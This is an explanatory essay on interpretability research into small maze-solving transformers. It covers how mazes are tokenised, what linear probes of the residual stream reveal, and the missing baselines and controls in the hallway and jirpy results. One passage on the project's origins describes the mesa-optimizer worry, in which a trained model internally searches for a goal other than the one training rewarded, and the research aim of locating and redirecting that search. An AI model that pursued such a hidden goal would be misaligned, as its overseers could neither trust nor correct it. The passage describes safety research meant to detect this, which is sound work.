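# Probing maze-solving transformers for world models and path representations

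## How a maze becomes text, and what a probe can show

Maze-solving transformers are small neural networks that read a maze as a line of text and write out the route from a start cell to a target cell. They share their basic design with the large language models behind chatbots, but have only about one to twenty million adjustable numbers, or parameters. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what happens inside neural networks, like mazes because they know each maze's layout, shortest route and wrong turns in advance. They can therefore ask fairly precisely whether a network holds a map of the maze, a record of the target, or the route itself before it writes its first step.

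The input text contains the maze's layout and target, but the network has to work out the route itself. Finding a map inside the network is therefore evidence about how it stores what it has read. To get evidence about planning, we have to probe for the route.

### A maze as a line of tokens

Most of this work builds its mazes with maze-dataset, a free Python library. Ivanitskiy, Shah and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *A Configurable Library for Generating and Manipulating Maze Datasets*. In the library a maze is a square grid of cells. An open passage between two neighbouring cells is a connection, and a wall is simply a missing connection. Here is a maze of 3 by 3 cells with eight connections, each cell labelled by row and column:

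```
(0,0)--(0,1)--(0,2)
         |      |
(1,0)--(1,1)  (1,2)
  |             |
(2,0)--(2,1)  (2,2)
```

The drawing never reaches the model. The model gets a string of tokens, the units in which a language model reads and writes:

```
ADJLIST_START
(1,0) <--> (2,0) ; (0,1) <--> (0,2) ; (1,1) <--> (0,1) ; (2,2) <--> (1,2) ;
(2,0) <--> (2,1) ; (0,0) <--> (0,1) ; (1,2) <--> (0,2) ; (1,0) <--> (1,1) ;
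ADJLIST_END
ORIGIN_START (0,1) ORIGIN_END
TARGET_START (2,2) TARGET_END
PATH_START (0,1) (0,2) (1,2) (2,2) PATH_END
```

The adjacency list, between the two ADJLIST markers, gives all the maze's connections in random order, with a semicolon after each. The origin and target come next, followed by the PATH_START token and the path. In this maze the path runs down the right-hand side. Only the adjacency list shows that moving down from (0,1) to (1,1) is wrong. That move gets just as close to the target in Manhattan distance as the correct one, but it leads to a dead end at (2,1), which is next to the target but separated from it by a wall.

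Each cell is a single token, so to an untrained model the neighbouring cells (0,1) and (0,2) are two unrelated symbols, and the digits in the brackets carry no information. The library can also write a coordinate as two separate numbers. The peer-reviewed version, *maze-dataset* (Ivanitskiy, Sandoval and colleagues, 2025), has 19 such settings, which combine into more than 5.8 million ways of writing the same maze. Interpretability researchers usually use one token per cell because it gives every cell a definite place in the text to examine.

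If a maze has no loops and every cell is reachable, its size determines the length of its connection list. Building such a maze from a single cell takes exactly one connection for each cell added, because a second would close a loop. A grid of n by n cells therefore has n² − 1 connections. Each takes up four tokens (two cells, the connecting arrow and the semicolon), so the list is 4(n² − 1) tokens long. The maze above has 8 connections, which take up 32 tokens, and a 6 by 6 maze has 35, which take up 140. This agrees with a plot in Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024), *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, where the semicolons of a 6 by 6 maze fall on every fourth position up to 140.

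Randomized depth-first search (RDFS) generates these loop-free mazes. The algorithm starts in some cell and repeatedly steps to a random unvisited neighbour, opening a connection each time. When it has no unvisited neighbour left, it backs up to the last cell that has one, and it stops once it has reached every cell. Exactly one route joins any two cells, which is convenient for training because every maze has one right answer. The library picks an origin and a target at random and finds the shortest path with A*, a standard search algorithm.

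Two maze variations matter for the experiments. In a forkless maze, no cell has more than two connections, so the solver chooses a direction at the start and then follows a corridor. An RDFS maze with percolation can have loops. *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (2024) describes making one by finishing an RDFS maze and then opening each remaining wall with a fixed probability p. Such a maze may have several shortest paths, so a model can give a correct answer that differs from the stored one.

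### From tokens to a written path

The models are decoder-only transformers, the design of the GPT series. Such a model turns every token into a vector, a list of a few hundred numbers, and keeps one vector at each position in the text. This running vector is the residual stream. Every layer reads it, computes something, and adds the result back in:

x ← x + attention(x), then x ← x + MLP(x)

The MLP is a small network that works on each position separately. Attention heads move information between positions. At a given position, a head scores that position and all earlier ones for relevance, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds a weighted mix of information from those positions to the vector at the current position. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare the residual stream to an addressable memory that heads read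 from and write to.

An attention head can only use information from the current token and earlier ones, so the vector at the third connection in the list contains nothing about the fourth. No position before the end of the list can hold the whole maze, so researchers looking for a complete map tend to examine PATH_START, the last token before the answer.

The model is trained to predict the next token. It converts its final vector at each position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and training adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token more probable. The model has to learn that walls are solid from example paths that never cross one, without being given the rule.

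Researchers test the trained model by generating a rollout. They give it the maze, the origin and the target, then repeatedly append its most probable next token to the text until it produces PATH_END. This procedure doesn't block illegal moves, and *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues, 2023) reports models that jump through walls and still finish on the target.

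The path begins with the origin, so the correct output at PATH_START is a cell that the model can copy from a few tokens back. The model doesn't have to choose between neighbouring cells until one token later, after it has written the origin. If the model computes the route only then, a researcher who examines only PATH_START will find no route and might wrongly conclude that the model never computes one.

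### What a linear probe measures

A residual stream vector is a list of a few hundred unlabeled numbers. A linear probe tests whether the vector contains a particular fact, for example that there is a wall below cell (2,3). The researcher runs the model on thousands of mazes, saves the vector at one chosen position and layer, and records whether the fact is true of each maze. Then she fits one weight for each number in the vector, so that the weighted sum is high when the fact is true and low when it is false. Finally, she checks whether the weights also work on new mazes.

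Ivanitskiy and colleagues write their probe for walls like this:

R_l(t) · p_l(x, y, dir) > 0.5 means that cell (x, y) has a wall on side dir

R_l(t) is the vector at token t after layer l, p_l is the list of fitted weights, and the dot stands for the weighted sum. Each layer, cell and side has its own probe, so there are 144 probes per layer for a 6 by 6 maze.

High accuracy on such a test is sometimes impressive, but it needs to be compared with a baseline. Of the 144 questions about a loop-free 6 by 6 maze, 24 concern the outer edge, where the answer is always "wall", as Ivanitskiy and colleagues note. The other 120 cover each of the 60 pairs of neighbouring cells twice, once from each side. Since 35 of these pairs are connected, "open" is the right answer to 70 of the 120 questions. Somebody who has never seen the maze can therefore get 94 out of 144 right, or 65 percent, by answering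 "wall" for the outer edge and "open" everywhere else. The problem is worse for questions about the route, because a short path leaves most cells off it, and a probe that always answers "not on the path" will usually be right.

Another worry is that the probe may learn the task itself rather than read the answer from the model. Millière and Buckner cite John Hewitt and Percy Liang for the warning that probes can pick up incidental correlations. In 2019 Hewitt and Liang proposed a check called the control task, which trains the same probe on random labels and measures how much better it does on the real ones. For example, each of the 36 cells could be coloured red or blue by coin toss, and a probe trained to report the colour of the target. If the vector records which cell is the target, a linear probe can learn the colours and will get them right in new mazes too, even though the model has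 no information about them. The probe reads the target from the vector and learns for itself which colour goes with each cell.

This problem becomes more serious with a more powerful probe. A linear probe can only compute weighted sums of its inputs, but a probe with hidden layers can do more complex computation. With enough capacity and training, it could in principle solve the maze itself from a vector that contains every connection, the origin and the target. Its success would then show only that the vector contains the information needed to find the route.

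Even if a simple probe has high accuracy and the baselines are low, so that the fact is in the vector, the model may not use it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. Someone with good enough instruments might recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would say that the pond represents the word.

According to mainstream philosophical theories, a model's activations represent something only if they carry information about it, influence behaviour in a way that matters to the task, and can be wrong about it. A probe tests only the first condition. To test the second, researchers have to change the activations. One common method is activation patching, in which they save an activation from a run on one maze and paste it into a run on another maze that differs by one connection. If the model then writes the path that fits the first maze,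 the activation influenced its behaviour. The third condition also has a concrete meaning in a maze. A model that walks through a wall because its internal map shows an opening there has misrepresented the maze, which is different from having no map.

### Othello, and facts that the prompt leaves out

The maze researchers took their method from work on the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer GPT model on 20 million randomly generated games, written as lists of moves. The vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc. After training, the model's top choice for the next move was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. The model had not just memorised its games, because when the researchers removed one of the four possible opening moves from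 the training data, along with every game that began with it, the error rate on ordinary test games rose only to 0.02 percent.

They then trained probes to predict whether each square of the board was empty, black or white. Always answering "empty" is wrong about 47 percent of the time. Linear probes on the trained model were wrong on at least 20 percent of squares, only somewhat better than the 27 to 29 percent for the same probes on a network with random weights. With a hidden layer added to the probes, the error fell to 1.7 percent at the best layer of the trained model but stayed above 25 percent on the random one. The probe's extra capacity can't explain that gap, since both networks got the same probe.

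The poor linear result turned out to be due to the labels. Neel Nanda and colleagues, in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), reused the same trained weights. As Millière and Buckner recount, they labeled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of by color, and linear probes could then read the board with high accuracy. A probe may therefore fail only because its labels don't match how the model represents the board. Yuan and Søgaard, in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), have since extended this work to seven language models and report up to 99 percent accuracy in recovering the board layout with a method that needs no labels.

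Li and colleagues also intervened on the activations, changing them until the probe classified one square's disc as black instead of white. They repeated the change at each later layer, because otherwise the model partly restored the original colour from information they had not changed. The predicted moves shifted towards those legal on the altered board. This is evidence that the model uses the board information the probe detects, and it is a large part of why Othello became the standard example.

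Every probing result on mazes has to be read differently from one on Othello, because the prompt states the maze's connections directly. An Othello transcript never states what the board looks like. A disc placed on move 5 may change colour on moves 10, 15 and 30, so working out its current colour requires applying the rules of capture over the whole game. In a maze, the prompt includes the connection between (0,1) and (0,2), so a probe that finds it at PATH_START shows that the model has carried the fact forward and stored it in a form that is easy to read. Gathering 35 scattered connections into one vector takes some organisation, but the only deduction is the small step of treating any connection that never appears as a wall.

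Facts about a maze differ in where the model could have got them. The connections, origin and target are given in the input. The route is computed, and so are the facts that lead up to it: which cells are dead ends, how far away the target is, and which branch of a fork leads to it. The geometry of the grid doesn't fit neatly into either group, because the model has to learn it in training, but it is the same for every maze and carries no information about any particular one. The computed facts are the counterpart of the Othello board. An accurate probe for walls recovers only given facts, so it does not show whether the model plans.

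Spies and colleagues quote Millière and Buckner's definition of world models as "structure-preserving, causally efficacious representations of properties of [a model's] input domain". They take "structure-preserving" to mean that the representation must reflect the structure of the environment as far as the task requires, and "causally efficacious" to mean that the model must use it. Some people mean more by the term. The earlier of Millière and Buckner's two companion papers, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), notes that machine learning researchers often have in mind an internal simulation that can predict the consequences of actions, and that there is no standard test for a world model.

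Under the narrower definition, a maze model can have a good world model and no plan. It would satisfy both halves of the definition if it held an accurate map and used it at every step to find which neighbouring cells are open, even if it chose between branches by a rule of thumb such as heading towards the target. In the 3 by 3 maze above, two directions would be equally good by that rule, so the model would choose wrongly about half the time.

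### What the maze project was looking for

The project started in 2023 at AI Safety Camp, which forms volunteers into research teams. Michael Ivanitskiy, a doctoral student in applied mathematics, led a team of nine. Ivanitskiy's proposal, *Understanding Search in Transformers*, was to study how transformers search, for safety reasons. Some accounts of how AI could go wrong involve a mesa-optimizer, a trained model that itself searches for ways to reach a goal, which may differ from the goal its training rewarded. If researchers could find the search process inside a model, they might be able to identify its goal. They might even be able to redirect the search by replacing the model's internal record of the goal and leaving the rest of the model unchanged.

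Several planned experiments addressed this directly. In one, every cell would have a label, and the model would learn to walk to the nearest cell whose label was in a secret target set. The researchers would then change the distribution of labels and see from where the model went whether it had learned the intended goal or one that coincided with it during training.

Reliably choosing the right branch at the first fork would show that a model had computed something about the maze beyond the next cell, but not that it held a sequence of steps. The proposal's main argument for mazes goes further, claiming that such a model must, in some sense, have solved the entire maze by the time it produces the first token. As noted, the first token is only a copy of the origin. More importantly, to choose correctly at a fork, the model needs to know only which branch contains the target, not the whole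 route. It might settle the first fork and leave the second until it gets there. The proposal acknowledged the underlying difficulty when it called the meaning of "finding search" a pretty open question.

Before it had results, the team published its hypotheses and a working distinction between search and heuristics. It defined search as explicitly considering possible future steps while choosing the next one, and a heuristic as a shortcut learned in training, such as a memorized solution to a recurring pattern. The team acknowledged that there is no sharp boundary between the two and that a sophisticated search might be hard to tell from a crude shortcut. It also thought it plausible that models this small would not learn systematic search at all.

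Some of the hypotheses concerned the map. Some attention heads might attend from a cell to its neighbours on the grid, and a circuit of at least two attention layers might find the current cell in the adjacency list and pick out the cells connected to it. Other hypotheses concerned the route. The model might follow several paths in parallel and keep the shortest, or it might discard dead ends, as a recurrent network trained on pictures of mazes seems to do. In the 3 by 3 maze, discarding dead ends means repeatedly removing every cell, other than the origin and the target, that is connected to only one remaining cell. This removes (0,0) and (2,1) first, then (2,0), (1,0) and (1,1) in turn, leaving only the path.

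The number of rounds matters because a transformer has a fixed number of layers, between six and twelve in the main maze models. A 6 by 6 maze can easily contain a dead-end corridor longer than that. If each layer performed one round, the model would run out of layers before it had cleared the corridor. The team concluded more generally that a model with fewer layers than the path has steps must either handle several steps at once, perhaps by treating a whole corridor as a single unit, or guess.

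Finally, the team expected that a model that chooses correctly at forks would have some representation of where it would go later. They suggested testing this directly by training a linear probe for each cell to predict whether that cell lies on the future path. This would have probed for a fact the model had to compute, whereas the probes that Ivanitskiy and colleagues reported later in 2023 were for walls.

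## Reading the walls from one token: the hallway and jirpy models

In December 2023 Ivanitskiy and colleagues published the project's first experimental results. Their main finding was that linear probes could reconstruct most of a maze from a single vector in one of their models, at the PATH_START token. Since the prompt gives the walls, this is evidence about storage, not planning. Researchers still cite the result as the starting point for work on maps in maze transformers. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026) does so, but credits the result to Nolte and colleagues.

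### Two models with different jobs

The team trained many transformers and looked closely at two, hallway and jirpy. Hallway learned only from mazes without forks, so it mostly had to follow a corridor and stop at the target. Jirpy learned from mazes of various sizes with several forks, and had to pick the right branch at each one. Jirpy was the team's best solver. On new 6 by 6 RDFS mazes, it produced exactly the right path 82 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for hallway.

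| | hallway | jirpy |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 6 | 12 |
| Numbers in the residual stream vector | 128 | 256 |
| Attention heads per layer | 4 | 16 |
| Parameters | about 1.2 million | about 9.6 million |
| Training mazes | 3 million, forkless | 5 million, varied |
| Tokens that counted in training | the whole text | the path only |

Anyone who checks these figures against the appendix of the paper will find the two parameter counts the wrong way round, with 9.6 million for hallway and 1.2 million for jirpy. The layer counts and widths show that this is a slip. In a standard GPT layer with vectors of d numbers, attention has four weight matrices of size d × d, and the MLP has two of size d × 4d. That makes about 12d² parameters per layer:

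hallway: 6 × 12 × 128² ≈ 1.18 million

jirpy: 12 × 12 × 256² ≈ 9.44 million

The token and position embeddings account for most of the small remainder. The counts are the right way round in the paper's main text and in the team's poster, *Structured Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, by Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues.

### 144 questions about one vector

The researchers ran jirpy on many mazes and saved the vector at PATH_START after each layer. They then used these vectors to fit the wall probes, 144 per layer for a 6 by 6 maze and 1,728 across all twelve layers. The 144 outputs from one layer form a drawing of the maze, which the researchers could compare with the real one.

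The probes' accuracy, averaged over all cells and directions in 15,000 mazes, peaked at layer 2 and declined in later layers. The researchers also show the layer 2 reconstructions of four randomly chosen mazes, with missed walls in one colour and falsely detected walls in another.

The researchers claim in the abstract that the vector is enough to "faithfully reconstruct the entire maze". That depends on the probes' accuracy, and even accuracy that sounds high can produce a rather poor map. They plot jirpy's accuracy without printing the number, but they write that the best models exceed 90 percent. At exactly 90 percent, about 14 of the 144 answers would be wrong in a typical maze. If the probes never missed an outer wall, they would get about 88 percent of the remaining sides right. A ten-step route uses ten connections, and if the errors were independent, the map would show all ten correctly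 only 28 percent of the time (0.88 to the tenth power). The map would need about 98 percent accuracy per connection to get all ten right as often as jirpy gets its whole path right.

So unless jirpy's probes were much more accurate than 90 percent, the model can't have relied only on the map they recovered. It may have stored the walls more accurately than a linear probe can read them. It may also have gone back to the adjacency list, which it can access at every step of the path.

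An early peak makes sense given how attention works. In one round of attention, PATH_START can only collect a mixture of vectors from single tokens. If the mixture includes both (0,1) and (0,2), it doesn't show whether they came from the same connection. A position in the list must first combine the connection's two cells, and PATH_START can then collect the combined vectors in a later round. Two rounds are enough for a list of any length, because attention can gather from every position at once. Spies and colleagues later found heads that perform the first step in other maze models.

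The decline after layer 2 is harder to interpret, and Ivanitskiy and colleagues don't explain it. One plausible reason is that the model's correct output at PATH_START is the origin. The last layers have to turn the vector into a prediction of that token, and what they add may make the walls harder to read. Other models show similar declines. *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA* (2025) describes probes on OpenVLA, a model that controls robots from camera images and instructions. The probes read changes in the robot's surroundings best from the middle layers and less well from later ones. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a six-layer transformer trained on the behaviour of agents in a grid world. Probe accuracy for an agent's current subgoal rose from 30 to about 50 percent around the middle of the network,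 but fell again near the output in models trained for more than 100,000 steps.

This kind of decline doesn't show that the information is gone. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so the walls may still be there in a form that a weighted sum can't recover. The decline also doesn't show that the model has stopped using the map, since later positions can read the PATH_START vector at layer 3 regardless of how it changes by layer 12.

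### Models with and without a map

The team also probed other transformers from its sweep, a batch of training runs with different settings. Five models solved mazes well and had probes with over 90 percent accuracy. The best probes were at layer 2 in four of these models and at layer 3 in the fifth, so jirpy was not the only model whose probe accuracy peaked early. In models that solved mazes poorly, the best probes were often at later layers and never exceeded 80 percent accuracy.

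Other models in the sweep solved mazes well even though the probes found no such map. The very best solvers all had one, and jirpy came first on both measures. According to the poster, not all transformers form linear world models, "but the best ones do". The researchers found that only model width and training length seemed to correlate with performance, and too weakly to support firm conclusions.

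The most informative models in the sweep solve mazes well even though a linear probe can't read a map from them at PATH_START. The map might be there in a nonlinear form, or in a linear form that doesn't match the probe's labels, as happened with black and white discs in Othello. The model might also look up connections in the list as it needs them, since a transformer can attend to every earlier position and doesn't need to copy the whole maze into one vector. A probe at PATH_START can't distinguish these cases.

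### The score to beat

The fixed guess from the previous section ("wall" for the 24 outer sides and "open" for the other 120) is right for 65 percent of sides in a loop-free 6 by 6 maze. Its accuracy is 79 percent in the corners, 69 percent along the rest of the border and 58 percent in the interior. A map of probe results by cell will therefore show higher accuracy around the border even if the model encodes nothing about the maze.

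The sweep is easier to judge without the outer edge. If the mazes were loop-free and 6 by 6, an overall accuracy of 90 percent would correspond to 88 percent on the 120 inner sides, and 80 percent overall would correspond to 76 percent. The fixed guess would get 58 percent of the inner sides right. The good probes beat it by a wide margin, and even the weak ones must have captured some information about the individual maze if they came close to 80 percent overall.

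The figure of 65 percent applies only to mazes that connect all 36 cells without loops. In general, a 6 by 6 maze with c connections has 2c open sides. Guessing "open" everywhere inside gets 24 + 2c answers right, and guessing "wall" everywhere gets 144 − 2c. The better of the two guesses depends on how many connections there are:

| 6 by 6 maze | Connections | Better fixed guess | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
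| Loop-free, only 20 cells reachable | 19 | wall everywhere | 74% |
| Loop-free, only 31 cells reachable | 30 | either | 58% |
| Loop-free, all 36 cells reachable | 35 | open inside | 65% |
| Same, with each remaining wall opened with probability 0.1 | 37.5 on average | open inside | 69% |

This matters because jirpy trained on several kinds of maze, many of them sparse, and the paper doesn't specify which kind the researchers used for the 15,000 probing mazes. If they used sparse ones, the baseline could be well above 65 percent. Separate probes can also do better than one rule for the whole maze, since each probe can learn how often its own side is open. RDFS doesn't necessarily connect every pair of neighbouring cells equally often, so 65 percent is a minimum for the baseline.

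None of this comes close to explaining a score above 90 percent on dense mazes, but it makes differences between models and layers hard to judge without knowing which mazes the researchers used.

### Which controls are missing

The researchers made useful comparisons of probes across layers, stages of training and models in the sweep, and they warned about the outer walls. They don't report a majority-guess baseline, a control task, probes on an untrained network or probes with a hidden layer. They also don't say whether they tested the probes on mazes not used to fit them.

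The missing control task, the test with random labels, probably matters least. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports a related check that trained control probes on labels shuffled between sequences. On a task about whether a count is odd or even, where the baseline was 50 percent, the control probes averaged between 49.8 and 50.2 percent and the real ones between 99.97 and 100 percent. Shuffling the wall labels between mazes would probably give a similar result, because a probe with 256 weights can't memorise random answers for many thousands of mazes and would end up close to the majority guess.

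The researchers don't report a split between training and test mazes, but this is also a fairly small worry, for the same reason. If they fitted each probe on about 15,000 mazes, it would have had nearly 60 mazes per weight and could have overfitted only slightly.

Probing an untrained network would be a more serious test. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang found that probes on one layer of ELMo, an early language model, were about as accurate at labeling parts of speech as probes on a random representation. A random network can preserve a lot of information about its input, including more of a maze's layout than one might expect.

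Each connection names two cells, so a cell appears in the adjacency list once for every connection it has. In the 3 by 3 maze from the previous section, the cell (0,1) appears three times and has only three neighbours, so it must be connected to all of them. The corner (0,0) appears once, and that appearance is for its connection with (0,1), so there must be a wall between (0,0) and (1,0). The same reasoning settles all twelve pairs of neighbouring cells, so someone could draw the whole maze knowing only how often each cell appears, not which cells appear together.

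A linear probe can't do such a chain of eliminations, and in larger mazes the counts won't always settle every wall. But it can use the counts directly, because a side is more likely to be open if the two cells it separates appear often. An untrained transformer would make the counts available too, because its attention heads spread their weight roughly evenly over the text, so each passes on roughly an average of all the tokens. Probes on such a network might well beat the fixed guess even though the network had learned nothing about mazes. Li and colleagues ran this control for Othello, but unfortunately the maze paper has no equivalent.

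Some of the paper's other results partly address this gap. The weak models in the sweep also receive adjacency lists as input, and no set of probes on them got above 80 percent. If word counts were enough for 90 percent, probes on at least some of the weak models would probably reach it. This isn't conclusive, since training could have made the counts harder to read in those models, but it suggests that the best models process the list in a way that makes the walls easier to read, beyond recording which cells appear in it.

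Repeating the probes on different sets of mazes would also have helped show whether they find the same direction each time. A probe's direction is its list of weights, seen as an arrow in the space of possible vectors. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) describes linear probes on a recurrent network that solves mazes. For facts about the whole maze, the researchers fitted each probe on 800 mazes and tested it on 200 others, using five different splits. Several probes reached between 78 and 85 percent accuracy but found noticeably different directions each time. If several quite different directions predict a fact about equally well, the accuracy of any one of them is poor evidence that the model uses it. Ivanitskiy and colleagues don't report such a comparison for jirpy's walls.

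### When the map appears

The researchers also trained a new set of probes on each checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training, to find out when the map forms in both models. In jirpy, the probes improved most during the same periods as the model's maze-solving. Hallway never developed a clear linear map.

The poster concludes from the second result that, in general, training a model to follow paths rather than solve mazes doesn't lead to a world model. There is a sensible argument for this. In a forkless maze, the model can write each step by looking up the current cell in the list and choosing the neighbour it hasn't just come from, without learning much about how the rest of the maze fits together. At a fork, it needs some information about where each branch leads.

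But the two models differ in much more than forks. Jirpy has eight times as many parameters, twice as many layers and vectors twice as wide, and it trained on more mazes. It also learned only from its predictions of the path, while hallway had to predict the tokens of the adjacency list too, which are mostly unpredictable because they come in random order. Any of these differences might have prevented a map from forming, though hallway's narrower vectors alone are not an obvious obstacle, since they have 128 numbers and a 6 by 6 grid has 60 pairs of neighbouring cells. Isolating the effect of forks would require training the same architecture in the same way on both kinds of maze, preferably several times.

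### The comparison with grokking

Ivanitskiy and colleagues connect jirpy's development to grokking, a sudden improvement in a model's performance on examples it hasn't trained on. In the best-known cases, a small network first memorises its training examples while still failing on new ones. Much later in training, it abruptly starts to get the new ones right. Earlier work that the team cites had linked this change to the formation of structured representations. *Linearly Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues, 2024), the workshop version of the maze paper, draws this parallel in its abstract, which describes the map as forming at the same time as a sharp rise in generalization.

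The full paper uses the more cautious phrase "grokking-like transitions", and the caution is justified. Grokking is striking because success on new examples comes long after success on the training examples. The maze experiments may have had hardly any such gap. Jirpy had five million training mazes, and in their description of the maze library Ivanitskiy and colleagues note that exact duplicates are rare even in large datasets. A model that goes through such a dataset once rarely sees the same maze twice, so its training accuracy already measures generalization. It isn't clear how many times jirpy went through the data, because a table in the appendix lists six passes but the caption mentions only one. In any case, a sharp rise in accuracy on new mazes happens in many training runs and isn't enough to establish grokking.

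The map and jirpy's ability to solve mazes improved together. The better map could have caused the better solving, but there are other possible explanations. For example, at some point in training, jirpy might have learned to combine the two cells of each connection into one vector at the semicolon. This would have helped it write the path, because it could then look up which cells are connected to the current one. It would also have made the connections much easier to collect at PATH_START. Both curves would then have risen together even if jirpy never used the connections collected at PATH_START.

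If jirpy encodes the walls at PATH_START, it may do so only as a side effect, without using them later. A transformer applies the same attention heads at every position, so a head that fetches the connections of the current cell while jirpy is writing the path also runs at PATH_START. There is no current cell yet at that point, so the head might spread its attention over many connections and gather a map of the maze. The natural alternative is that later positions read the walls, because jirpy only has to predict the origin at PATH_START, the walls don't help with that, and training would have no reason to build a map that the model doesn't use.

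The checkpoint evidence for a map also comes from a single training run, so we can't know whether the map and the ability would rise together again or whether one would sometimes come first. The study of subgoals in a grid world, by comparison, averaged its probe results over ten separately trained models. A causal role for the map would be more plausible if it regularly appeared before the jump in accuracy in a few more runs of jirpy, and less plausible if it regularly appeared afterwards.

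Even many runs would show only the order of events. In the sweep, some models solved mazes well even though the probes found no map in them, so models don't generally need a map that the probes can find. Jirpy might still depend on its own map, but Ivanitskiy and colleagues describe the evidence for a causal role as "suggestive but incomplete". To test this, researchers would have to change the walls in jirpy's internal map and see whether its path changed to match. Spies and colleagues later reported that trying this on the earlier models, with directions from linear probes, had not worked. The models may have ignored the map, or the directions may have been good enough to read the walls but not to change them.

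## Attention heads, the target and the next step

To solve a maze, jirpy needs a map of the walls, the target, which is given in the prompt, and the correct branch at every fork, which it has to compute. Ivanitskiy and colleagues didn't train probes for the target or the correct branches, but they report how well both models perform, where a few attention heads attend, and which next steps jirpy favours at each layer. This evidence is fairly good for the target but much weaker for the route.

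### Reaching the target through walls

The researchers scored the rollouts on 256 new mazes of each kind in three ways. A rollout is exactly correct if it matches the shortest path. It is valid if it never crosses a wall, though it may double back. It reaches the target if the last cell it names is the target, however it got there. The researchers also tested single tokens, by giving the model the correct path up to some point and checking only what it wrote next. These are the results on RDFS mazes:

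| | jirpy, 6 by 6 | hallway, 6 by 6 | jirpy, 7 by 7 | hallway, 7 by 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout exactly correct | 82.4% | 24.2% | 29.3% | 36.7% |
| Rollout valid | 84.0% | 37.5% | 29.7% | 41.4% |
| Rollout reaches the target | 99.2% | 94.5% | 98.4% | 76.6% |
| First step away from the origin | 86.7% | 67.2% | 60.2% | 65.6% |
| Random cell between the endpoints | 99.2% | 92.2% | 88.7% | 97.3% |
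| Target as the last cell | 100% | 93.4% | 95.7% | 94.5% |

The percentages for jirpy on 6 by 6 mazes convert to 41 invalid rollouts, which broke the rules of the maze, and only two rollouts that missed the target. At least 39 of the invalid rollouts therefore ended on the target. On 7 by 7 mazes, at least 176 of the 180 invalid rollouts did. A last cell chosen at random from a 7 by 7 maze would be the target about once in 49 tries, so jirpy clearly uses the target when it writes the end of a path.

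That is still far from using it to find the route. Every path in the training data begins with the origin and ends with the target, and both cells are in the prompt for the model to copy. In the 3 by 3 maze from the first section, a model could go from (0,1) down to (1,1), follow the corridor to the dead end at (2,1), and then write (2,2) and PATH_END, crossing a wall to reach the target. In some of the paper's sample rollouts, a model similarly gets stuck in a dead end and goes on to the target anyway.

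A model that had computed the whole correct route before starting would not enter the dead end. In the mazes where jirpy does enter it, the model has either no complete route or a wrong one, perhaps because its map contains an opening that the maze doesn't have. We can't determine which from the rollouts.

The difference between reaching the target and finding the correct path is clearer on larger mazes. Jirpy's training mazes were dense only within 6 by 6 subgrids. On dense 7 by 7 mazes, its share of exactly correct paths falls from 82.4 to 29.3 percent, but it still reaches the target almost as often. Jirpy can therefore end on the target without finding the correct path, so reaching the target is weak evidence of planning. Ivanitskiy and colleagues mention in their poster that later models, which encode token positions differently, perform much better on unfamiliar maze sizes.

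### The first step away from the origin

A model's first step is the best behavioural test of whether it has computed something about the route. Inside a corridor, the model only has to pick the neighbour that isn't the previous cell. At the origin there is no previous cell to rule out, so unless the origin is a dead end, the model has to choose between two or more open directions. Jirpy gets the first step right in 86.7 percent of 6 by 6 mazes, compared with 99.2 percent for a random cell between the endpoints.

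To judge the 86.7 percent, we need to know how well guessing would do. In a loop-free maze only one neighbour of the origin leads to the target, so if the origin has d connections, picking an open neighbour at random is right with probability 1/d. A 6 by 6 maze has 35 connections, and each belongs to two cells, so the 36 values of d add up to 70. The average of 1/d can't be lower than one divided by the average of d. If every cell is equally likely to be the origin, this gives

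success rate of guessing ≥ 36/70 ≈ 51 percent

The real figure is a little higher because a dead end has only one way out, so no guess is needed there. In the 3 by 3 maze, for example, the same formula gives a lower bound of 9/16, or 56 percent, but the actual average is 65 percent.

Jirpy is far above this floor on 6 by 6 mazes, and the sampling error with 256 mazes is only about four percentage points either way. Hallway's 67.2 percent is only a little better than guessing. On 7 by 7 mazes the floor is 49/96, again 51 percent, and jirpy's 60.2 percent is not very impressive.

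Random guessing is a weak baseline, though. A model could also move to whichever open neighbour is closer to the target, which needs no search. Or it could ignore the target and always enter the larger branch, since a random target is more likely to be there. If a maze were one long corridor through all 36 cells, this second rule would be right 76 percent of the time. Comparing branch sizes takes some knowledge of the whole maze, but it doesn't require finding a route. Ivanitskiy and colleagues don't report a score for either rule, so we know that jirpy does better than guessing but not how much of that comes from search.

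They plot the success of both models and a random baseline against path length. The baseline follows corridors and picks a random way on at each fork. Jirpy does about equally well on short and long paths, but the baseline's success is also roughly flat, so flatness alone isn't evidence that Jirpy plans ahead. Hallway solves some very short mazes and struggles with longer ones, where it is more likely to meet a fork.

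A wrong first step rules out an exactly correct rollout. If the first-step scores and the rollouts come from the same 256 mazes, then jirpy failed on 45 mazes, 34 of them at the first step, and completed 95 percent of the paths it started correctly. Jirpy may choose the whole route at the start. A more modest explanation is that later choices could be easier because the way back is already ruled out and less of the maze remains to cross. Scores for each fork along the path, sorted by the length of the wrong branch, would help to distinguish these explanations, but the paper reports scores only for the first step and for random cells.

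Hallway's results on forkless mazes, the kind it was trained on, are odd. The only real decision in a forkless maze is the first step. Hallway got that step right in 71.5 percent of 6 by 6 forkless mazes, and only 38.3 percent of its rollouts were exactly correct. The researchers suggest that the prompts may have been shorter than those in training. Hallway is a good model for studying how a transformer follows a path, but a poor one for studying how it chooses between directions. Unfortunately, all the attention heads the paper describes in detail are in hallway.

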